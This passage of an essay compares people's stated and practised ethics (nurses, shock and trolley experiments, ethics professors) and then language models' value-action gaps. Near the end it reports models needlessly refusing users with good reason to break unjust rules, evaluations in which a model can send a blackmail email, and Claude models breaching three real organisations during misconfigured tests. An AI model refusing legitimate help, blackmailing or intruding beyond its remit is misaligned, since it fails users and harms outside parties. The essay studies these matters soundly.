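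The interviewer can also ask what would have happened if the expert had done nothing, or whether the incident resembled an earlier one. One commander ordered a crowd back from a fire because he remembered a billboard crashing into the street after its supports had burned away. A report that he moved the crowd for safety would have left out why he recognised the danger.

In an interview like this, the nurse would tell the story of the evening and then go back to the moment when the man asked about his son. The interviewer would ask what she noticed first and whether a new nurse would have noticed it. She might say that he asked without looking at her, and that patients who want a straight answer usually watch her face. This detail is more useful to a learner than her general remark about sparing him, because it gives the learner something to look for in the next patient.

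Experts who teach without such questions can leave out a lot. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014) compared three experts' filmed lessons on an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck with a list of steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the experts who taught omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting.

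The sample was tiny, and other surgeons might have drawn up a different list. But the experts omitted decisions most often, and a collection of moral testimony is mainly about decisions. Even with prompting, they still left out a third of the steps. There is also no agreed list of steps for answering a dying man, so nobody could calculate how much the nurse left out.

Other research on nurses suggests how much of what they learn from experience can go unrecorded. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, uses interviews to describe how nurses in neonatal intensive care watch for necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Any infant in the unit is likely to show each early sign at some point, so a list of signs wouldn't be enough. Experienced nurses follow small changes over time and recognise when several belong together, but the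 textbooks taught little of this. Researchers have since used similar interviews widely in medicine. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies from 13 countries of how clinicians make decisions.

The method can't guarantee that the nurse's answers are true. A detailed question may prompt a sincere but false reason as easily as a vague question. Asking what she saw is safer than asking why she acted, because a log, a recording or a colleague can sometimes confirm that the man looked away.

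### What experts can't explain

Klein and MacGregor found that experienced commanders often recognised a situation as typical, thought of the usual response, and imagined carrying it out if they had time, without choosing between options. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from a highway overpass. He thought of one kind of harness, saw that it wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment for the same reason, and then imagined using a ladder belt, which he tried. He never compared the three. Interviewers could learn this sequence, but not everything that made one imagined response look right and another wrong.

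The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, went further in "What Is Morality?" (1990), arguing that ethical skill develops through the same five stages as other skills, from the novice, who follows rules, to the expert, who sees what a situation calls for and responds without deliberating. They consider this immediate response the highest form of ethical skill and argue that principles matter mainly to people who are still learning or whose intuition has failed them. Elsewhere they warn that asking experts for their rules forces them to fall back on what they learned as beginners. If they are right, the nurse's most articulate explanation might describe how she worked in her first year.

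The comparison with chess or firefighting is weakest on feedback. A chess player learns who won, and a commander sees whether the fire goes out. Kahneman and Klein, who began as opponents on the subject, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition should be trusted only where situations have regular patterns and people have a chance to learn them. The nurse's patient died without telling her whether he would have preferred the truth. After thirty years she may have excellent judgement or just a fixed habit, and she would feel equally certain either way. Trained responses can also include prejudice. A nurse might come more quickly to patients who remind her of her own family without noticing, and a machine that learned her tacit values perfectly would learn that bias too.

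Drawing on McDowell and other philosophers, Joris Graff argues in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) that moral competence requires moral sensitivity, an uncodified skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. In his view, machines that follow fixed rules are too rigid to have this skill. Machines that learn from examples may go wrong like Wittgenstein's pupil, because they don't share the human activities and reactions that Wittgenstein called a form of life. Graff allows that machines might still work in restricted areas of public morality, where this sensitivity matters less.

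Groff and Symons see a similar limit. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine trained on many praiseworthy decisions could behave as well as a nice teenager. But they don't think it could decide wisely whether to lie to protect someone's feelings, which is the nurse's problem.

As with McDowell's argument, the lack of explicit rules doesn't by itself prevent a neural network from learning the skill. When people describe their reactions in a language model's training text, they also give evidence of which cases they find alike. From enough stories about attempts at comfort that felt condescending, a model might learn a boundary that no single narrator had drawn. Tests on unfamiliar cases are needed to check whether it has learned the right one, since Graff is right that success on familiar cases doesn't settle this.

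A collection of stories lacks whatever its narrators couldn't describe. If a nurse responded to something in a dying man's face, a thousand accounts in which nurses wrote only that "he looked as if he needed it" would add little. Video could supply some of what is missing, but few people would want to be filmed while dying.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that even a complete record wouldn't be enough. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man named Adam whose father is in a coma. With exceptional care, the father will probably live another decade in reduced health. If he dies, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly that night.

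Sparrow thinks most readers will find this shallow. Nobody would object if Adam had used an app to calculate his mortgage payments or followed a mechanic's advice about his car, because it doesn't matter who works out those answers. But Adam's dilemma is his own in a way that a sum isn't, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision and not the app's.

Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow also argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. The same words can be profound when spoken by a person of great integrity and banal when printed on a tea towel. When the retired nurse tells a student to ring the family before going in, her thirty years of nursing and the evening she regrets give the advice its weight. A machine has no such life to give its words weight, so Sparrow concludes that nobody can teach a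 machine ethics from a collection of ethical claims, whether they come from textbooks or from people's responses to dilemmas.

But advice can be right even if the adviser lacks authority. A chatbot that has never sat with a dying man may correctly advise a new nurse to ring the son, and the son may arrive in time. Sparrow accepts that ethical questions have right and wrong answers, and that machines can make choices with better or worse consequences. He would probably reply that authority and correctness can't be fully separated, because on Gaita's view shallow or sentimental thinking is itself a way of being wrong about ethics, not just a cause of mistakes. That objection is serious for a chatbot that presents itself as a wise friend, but weaker for a system that only has to avoid deceiving patients.

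Sparrow's argument also gives a reason to prefer life narratives to anonymous verdicts. If a remark deserves more weight because of who made it, a dataset that removes the speaker discards information a model could use. A model could learn to take the nurse's advice more seriously than a stranger's, although the life behind that advice is still described from her own point of view.

### Religions that people live

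Some AI companies have begun to consult religious leaders about how their models should behave. Anthropic says it has met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In Republic World's *To Make AI Morally Good, Tech Companies Are Turning to Religion* (2026), Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, says that people tend to think of religion as a rule book, an idea that best fits the scriptural, mainly Abrahamic religions. He warns that extracting principles from every religion will therefore favour some and distort others, particularly those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. Treating religion as a rule book also leaves out the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways followers live.

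Summarising a custom can lose something important, even in a scriptural religion. Many Jewish families arrange for someone to stay with a relative's body until burial. A developer might summarise this custom as respect for the dead. A hospice chatbot that had learned only that summary might advise a nurse to tidy the room, close the door quietly and leave, which would seem respectful to her but appal the family. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar and member of Meta's Oversight Board, raises another worry, that a model will mix traditions until none of them makes sense.

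Keane objects to extracting principles, which leaves room for learning from accounts of practice. The family could explain what they did that night, who stayed and what would have upset them. But people rarely describe what they do every week, for the reasons Gordon and Van Durme give, and clergy at a meeting may talk more about doctrine than daily life. Anthropic says it is looking for accumulated thinking about how good character forms, without adopting any one tradition's worldview. That is closer to what Keane thinks matters than a list of rules would be, but a model could still learn to discuss how character forms without learning what to do when a family arrives.

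### What conduct and comparisons capture

Demonstrations are the best evidence of trained responses, as long as the record includes what the person was responding to. In Sumers and colleagues' game, hiding the features from teachers made written teaching much worse but did not harm demonstrations. Someone who watched a nurse for a month could learn when she sits down and how long she waits, even if she had never mentioned either.

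A log that leaves out her cues is much less useful. Suppose half her patients look frightened and half look calm, and she tells the frightened ones a comforting lie and the calm ones the truth. If the log doesn't record how they looked, her answers will seem random. A system that imitates the log as accurately as possible will lie to half its patients, whether or not they look frightened.

A different advantage of preference labels is that people can often recognise what they can't describe. Polanyi's witnesses could pick out a nose, and readers of *Goofus & Gallant* could tell which boy had behaved badly much more easily than they could name the principle. A rater might likewise reject a reply as cold without knowing which word made it so. But the rater reads the replies on a screen and never sees the patient, so they may use a different kind of judgement from an experienced nurse at a bedside.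 Klein and MacGregor's commanders didn't compare options, so asking experts to choose between two replies may not draw on their expertise. Labels also don't reveal an assumption that both replies share, just as comparing two paths to the same goal didn't show whether the goal mattered.

Good demonstrations are more useful than labels for teaching tacit bedside skill, but labels are more useful for a chatbot if everything it does appears on the screen. Neither method shows whether a response reflects a value the person would endorse, a habit or a prejudice. To investigate this, a researcher could record nurses in training sessions with actors, play the recordings back, pause where each nurse sat down or looked away, and ask what she had seen. If she couldn't say, the researcher could still examine the actor's face in the recording.

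## The difference between stated and practised ethics, in people and in models

The same recordings could show a nurse acting against her own advice. She might write that patients deserve the truth, then lie to the actor playing her patient by saying the phone line has been bad. Her stated values, which she professes, would then differ from her enacted values, which her conduct expresses. This gap need not involve confabulation, because she could correctly explain why she lied and still believe that nurses shouldn't lie. A model trained on her writing would answer the next patient differently from one trained on the recordings of her.

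### Real shocks and imagined ones

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, a participant could pay part of a pound to make it milder or the whole pound to cancel it. They kept whatever they didn't spend, and a random multiplier could raise it to as much as £200. Participants met the volunteer first, felt a mild shock themselves, and saw the volunteer's hand on video after each decision. (The volunteer was working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand.)

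Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said how much they would keep. The average was £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The participants with real money kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Most people seem to expect the opposite, since 74% of the 88 people in a separate survey predicted that participants would keep less when the money and the shocks were real.

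The samples were small, and the two groups didn't face quite the same choice. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while the real one let them give up a few pence at a time to make the shocks milder. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tried three more hypothetical versions: a longer description, a computer version with all 20 decisions, and a copy of the real experiment in which people imagined the money and the shocks. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed. In the last one, they kept about as much as the participants with real money.

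That result is useful to anyone who collects moral testimony. People in the last version were still only saying what they would do, so part of the gap came from how much detail they were given. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that people given few details fall back on the rule against harming others. If so, people will mostly answer a bare question such as "Would you lie to a dying patient?" with their ideals. An interviewer who first takes the nurse through the late hour, the man's face and the next patient's medication may get an answer closer to what she would do.

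People's actions don't always look worse than their stated ethics. In a trolley dilemma, you can divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes a version with mice. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that after 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine didn't actually give any shocks. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% didn't press the button, while 34% of the 83 who only read about the choice said they wouldn't press it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to hurt one animal to spare five, and the answer determines which group chose better.

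The students in the room had also rated ten written dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those who favoured sacrificing one to save several were not significantly more likely to press the button, although ratings of the same dilemmas did predict what the other group said it would do. Evans and Brandt replied that one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two differ significantly. They tested the difference and found that it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and said that the study had too few participants to settle the question. Many of the students also doubted the set-up. On average, the students put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, though most still felt very uncomfortable.

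*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a larger attempt that used people instead of the mice and gave real shocks. Its 794 participants chose whether a painful shock went to two people or to a third person instead. Their earlier answers to written dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, according to the paper, but Dries Bostyn, one of the researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

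Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain out evenly. Their reasons show that they were applying a principle of fairness to a changed situation, since somebody had now been hurt. A learner that had only the two choices, and treated them as samples of one preference, would instead infer that these people had no firm view. Others gave reasons that the usual comparison of one victim against two leaves out. They told Bostyn and his colleagues that the pair at least had each other, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

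### Ethics professors and their students

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have looked for evidence that the gap between stated and practised ethics is smaller in people who study ethics professionally. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) compares ethics professors with other philosophers on 17 measures. Ethicists answered 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, and other philosophers answered 59%. At conferences, 12% of the audience left rubbish behind, in ethics sessions and other sessions alike. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, though the borrowers may not have been ethicists. Across all the observations, ethicists fell short of the assumed norm 20.8% of the time, and other philosophers 21.1%.

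For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They promised half the people they wrote to that a reply would earn $10 for a charity, so they could compare what people said about giving with something they did.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
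| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied without the promise of a donation | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Replied with the promise of a donation | 59% | 67% | 55% |

The figures on meat don't prove that any particular ethicist was a hypocrite. Forty per cent of ethicists did not rate eating meat as bad, and everyone who had eaten it could in principle belong to that group. The comparison with professors in other subjects is more telling, because ethicists were about three times as likely to disapprove of eating meat but only eight percentage points less likely to have just eaten it. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were neither more nor less likely than the other professors to act in line with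 their stated views.

The figures on charity show that people's reports of their conduct can differ from the conduct itself. Philosophers outside ethics said they gave the least, yet they were the only group detectably more likely to reply when promised a charitable donation in return. The survey also included checks for answers that make people look good, and 56% of the philosophers, including ethicists, gave at least one suspicious answer. When the retired nurse says she always rang the family, a careful learner should allow for some exaggeration.

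Moral argument may still change conduct. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses into two groups. One half read an essay against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other half did the same with an essay on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video on their topic. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts, which covered 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% to 45%. In the charity group, it stayed at 52%. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would have no detectable effect, while Cokelet and Singer had predicted that it would have one.

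In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. So the class affected both what students said and what they bought. But the argument may not have been the cause, because vegetarians led all the discussions on meat and the optional video showed factory farms. Students could also have eaten burgers off campus instead. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) again reported that students ate less meat, in a second study of 730 students in three more classes.

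### Which values a machine should learn

Suppose a developer has an essay in which the nurse argues for honesty with patients, and a log in which she tells comforting lies. The argument for trusting the log is that people can state a principle without having to act on it. FeldmanHall's readers could say they would give up £20 for a stranger without losing any money. Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference and trace to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The nurse also wrote her essay at a desk, but when she lied she had the patient in front of her and could see things that the essay leaves out. A chatbot trained on the essay might tell every dying patient every painful truth, which she has never done and might be horrified to watch.

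But some of what shaped her conduct, such as exhaustion or grief, has no bearing on what a machine should do. The same is true of money. If an assistant learned from the participants in the shock experiment how to make such decisions for its user, it would let a stranger suffer so that the user could keep about £12 out of £20. Judging by the written answers, few users would say that this reflects their values.

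The argument for learning from stated ideals is that people regret much of what they do. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug and also wants to be rid of that desire. An assistant that learned only from a record of his drug-taking would remind him to buy more. His statement that he wishes he could stop is the only sign of the desire he identifies with. The retired nurse's account of being unable to watch the man's face is the same kind of evidence.

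People's stated ideals can also be worse than their conduct. Jonathan Bennett's essay "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) discusses how Huck, in Mark Twain's novel, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, because he has accepted that Jim is somebody's property. A machine that learned Huck's stated ethics would hand Jim over. Honesty with patients is a far better ideal than Huck's, but the nurse may have learned it in a form that leaves no room for mercy. If so, lying could have been wiser than following the ideal in her essay.

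A developer can use both sources. The mismatch between them is also evidence, because different explanations of it predict different things about the rest of the person's life.

| What a learner could check | She believes in honesty but gives way under pressure | She praises honesty because her colleagues expect it | Her rule has an exception she never wrote down |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does she lie? | Mostly when she is tired or upset | Mostly when nobody is likely to find out | Only when the patient can no longer use the truth |
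| How does she talk about it later? | With regret | As little as possible | She defends it |
| Does she try to make lying less likely? | Yes | Only if somebody is watching | No, because she sees no need |

Each explanation calls for a different chatbot. If she gives way under pressure, the chatbot should follow her essay and help with the part she finds hard, perhaps by looking up the son's number before she goes in. If she is only repeating what colleagues expect, the essay is better evidence of the ward's values than of hers. If she has an unwritten exception, the developer should ask her to state it and teach it to the chatbot.

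Her later habit of ringing the family first helps to decide between the three explanations. Suppose the learner starts by treating them as equally likely. Using invented numbers, suppose also that a nurse would take up this habit with probability 0.5 if she believed in honesty but gave way, and with probabilities 0.05 and 0.1 under the other two explanations. The probability that she believes in honesty but gave way then rises from 0.33 to about 0.77 (0.5 / 0.65). The habit is strong evidence because it took effort on every shift and made the lie harder to tell. A log of the ward's outgoing calls could confirm that she kept it up.

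A learner needs both words and conduct to learn this difference. Demonstrations alone would show the lie and the phone calls without connecting them, and the essay alone would give no sign of trouble. Preference labels are a poor substitute for either. A rater who picks the honest reply doesn't have to deliver it, so the label resembles the answers of the people who only read about the shocks. The developer still needs normative assumptions, for example that exhaustion excuses a lie but doesn't justify it, while a patient's inability to use the truth might justify it.

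### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Language models can also have a gap between stated and practised ethics, whichever values their developers chose. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he divides it into analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons and so know which actions they support, and practical competence, a disposition to take those actions. Someone can know exactly what is right without being inclined to do it, and people who argue badly about ethics can still behave well.

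Lazar says his group has mostly studied the analytical kind. He thinks it may be a step towards the practical kind, but he calls this a bet and notes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the quickest way to do so. Judging by the figures on ethics professors, those people seem to be right.

Recent models do very well at analysing moral cases. *Discerning What Matters*, the earlier study in which irrelevant detail misled several models, used only twelve cases. Lazar and his colleagues have since generated 1,000 and added distractions, including a surrounding chat transcript. The models picked out much the same morally relevant features with or without the distractions. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to reveal differences between good models, although one very small model did badly on it.

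A model's stated values are harder to determine than they may seem. Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set ordered so that every statement should be more worth choosing than the one before. For example, a set might begin with saving one life, then two lives, then five. They then had models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pairing. Against the same alternative, a model with coherent preferences should choose a later statement in a set at least as often as an earlier one. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model with only pretraining scored 10%.

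If a model fails this test on a subject, it may have no settled preference on that subject that its conduct could contradict. Lazar suspects that models are more coherent on subjects close to their safety training, but his group hasn't yet tested this explanation. He also stresses that the experiment was never meant to predict what a model would do in practice.

Another study by his group comes closer to measuring conduct. The group had models respond to users who wanted help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok, from xAI, instead helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between the two kinds better, but they too refused some users who had good reason to break a rule.

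Refusing a user counts as conduct in a way that picking an answer in a quiz does not. Lazar blames the needless refusals on training that favours compliance, and thinks the models can see what is wrong with the rules. If so, their practical competence lags behind their analytical competence. One could test this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, whether the rule deserved obedience, then comparing its answer with how it responded to the user.

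### When the "action" is another answer

Several teams have made such comparisons, usually with written choices in place of actions. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra first asked models how much they agreed with a value in a scenario set in a particular country, then had them choose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. Their dataset contains about 14,800 such actions across twelve countries and eleven social topics. The models' choices often didn't match their stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied between models and scenarios.

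Ruoxi Xu and colleagues report similar mismatches in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025), which pairs questions about opinions with questions about what to do in a matching situation. They also found that training a model on only one kind of question had weak and unpredictable effects on its answers to the other, so teaching a model to profess better values may not reliably improve its conduct.

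Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) had somewhat more success in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They trained three small open models to give one value, such as security or achievement, the lowest rating on a six-point survey scale while leaving their ratings of other values unchanged. Then they had the models judge conflicts from "Am I the Asshole". For most values, the verdicts moved in the expected direction. For instance, a model trained to rate security low should be more likely to blame someone who refuses to lend a friend money because they fear getting back into debt. Conformity was an exception. Training the models to rate it low moved the verdicts slightly in the direction opposite to the one expected in all three models.

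A model's answers to a survey can affect how it judges a story. But judging a stranger's quarrel is not the same as acting, and Nie and colleagues call their tests proxies for behaviour. Their study also shows whether a change in one kind of answer spreads to another, not how far the two disagreed to begin with.

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) built LitmusValues, a test that infers a model's values from its choices rather than from what it says it values. The test gives models dilemmas in which an AI has to favour one value over another, such as truthfulness over care, and ranks the values by which ones the model favours. The rankings helped to predict risky choices in the dilemmas and harmful behaviour on a separate benchmark. The test measures revealed preferences, but only through answers to written dilemmas.

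In all these tests except the one on refusals, the "action" is more text about what somebody should do. Suppose a hospice chatbot agrees in a survey that patients deserve the truth, then picks "blame the phone line" from two options. The researchers have shown that its answers are inconsistent, which is worth knowing, but they are comparing a sparse hypothetical question with a slightly richer one, much like two of FeldmanHall's imaginary versions. The answers may also depend more on the format than on the model's values. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han compared models' general principles with their choices in particular situations and found that a minor change in the prompt could often reverse the choice.

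Chance can also create an apparent gap between stated and practised ethics, just as it can make a person's answers vary from day to day. If the chatbot recommends telling the truth in 80% of independent runs and tells it in 80%, a single answer and a single action will disagree 32% of the time, even though the chatbot is as honest in practice as in theory. It is better to compare the two rates in the same situation over many runs. A chatbot that recommended honesty in 80% of runs but practised it in only 40% would show a real difference.

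It would also help to let the model act. Researchers could give a ward chatbot a simulated call log, a way to message relatives and a patient who asks about his son. They could then compare whether it sent the patient a false message with what it said when someone asked for advice about the same situation. *Teaching Claude Why* uses tests of this type, in which a model can send the email that carries out the blackmail. Most people in the shock experiment believed in the set-up after meeting the volunteer and feeling a shock, but a capable model may recognise an invented office as a test. Lazar expects this problem in harder versions of his refusal study.

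### The breaches of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The breaches illustrate Kutasov and colleagues' warning that a perfect score on their tests doesn't guarantee safety. Those tests tempt a model to do harm for the sake of its own survival or goals. In a cybersecurity evaluation, breaking into a system is usually the assignment, so a model that resists every temptation to blackmail an engineer could still do damage there without any temptation.

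Even in familiar situations, a model that behaved well in every test may still misbehave later. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without misbehaving. Over a million similar tasks, it would misbehave about 3,000 times. This calculation assumes that later tasks resemble the test, and a misconfigured evaluation makes that assumption doubtful.

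The breaches are poor evidence that Claude professes one set of values and acts on another. A model could sincerely hold, as far as a model can, that nobody should break into a real organisation, and still break into one that it mistook for a practice target. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has harmed him, but nobody would infer that she doesn't care about his health. To establish a gap between a model's stated values and the ones it acts on, investigators would need to know what it had been told to do, what signs it had that the target was real, and whether it would have said, given the same information, that going ahead was acceptable.

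Mistakes can still reveal something about values. If a nurse gave a drug even though the label on the bottle looked odd, her colleagues would learn how careful she is about her patients' safety. A researcher could examine the same kind of care in a model by building a sealed network and adding signs, one at a time, that a target belongs to a real organisation. In half of the runs the model would advise somebody else on whether to stop, and in the other half it would decide for itself. If it advised stopping after the second sign but carried on until the fifth when the task was its own, there would be a gap between what it recommends and what it does.
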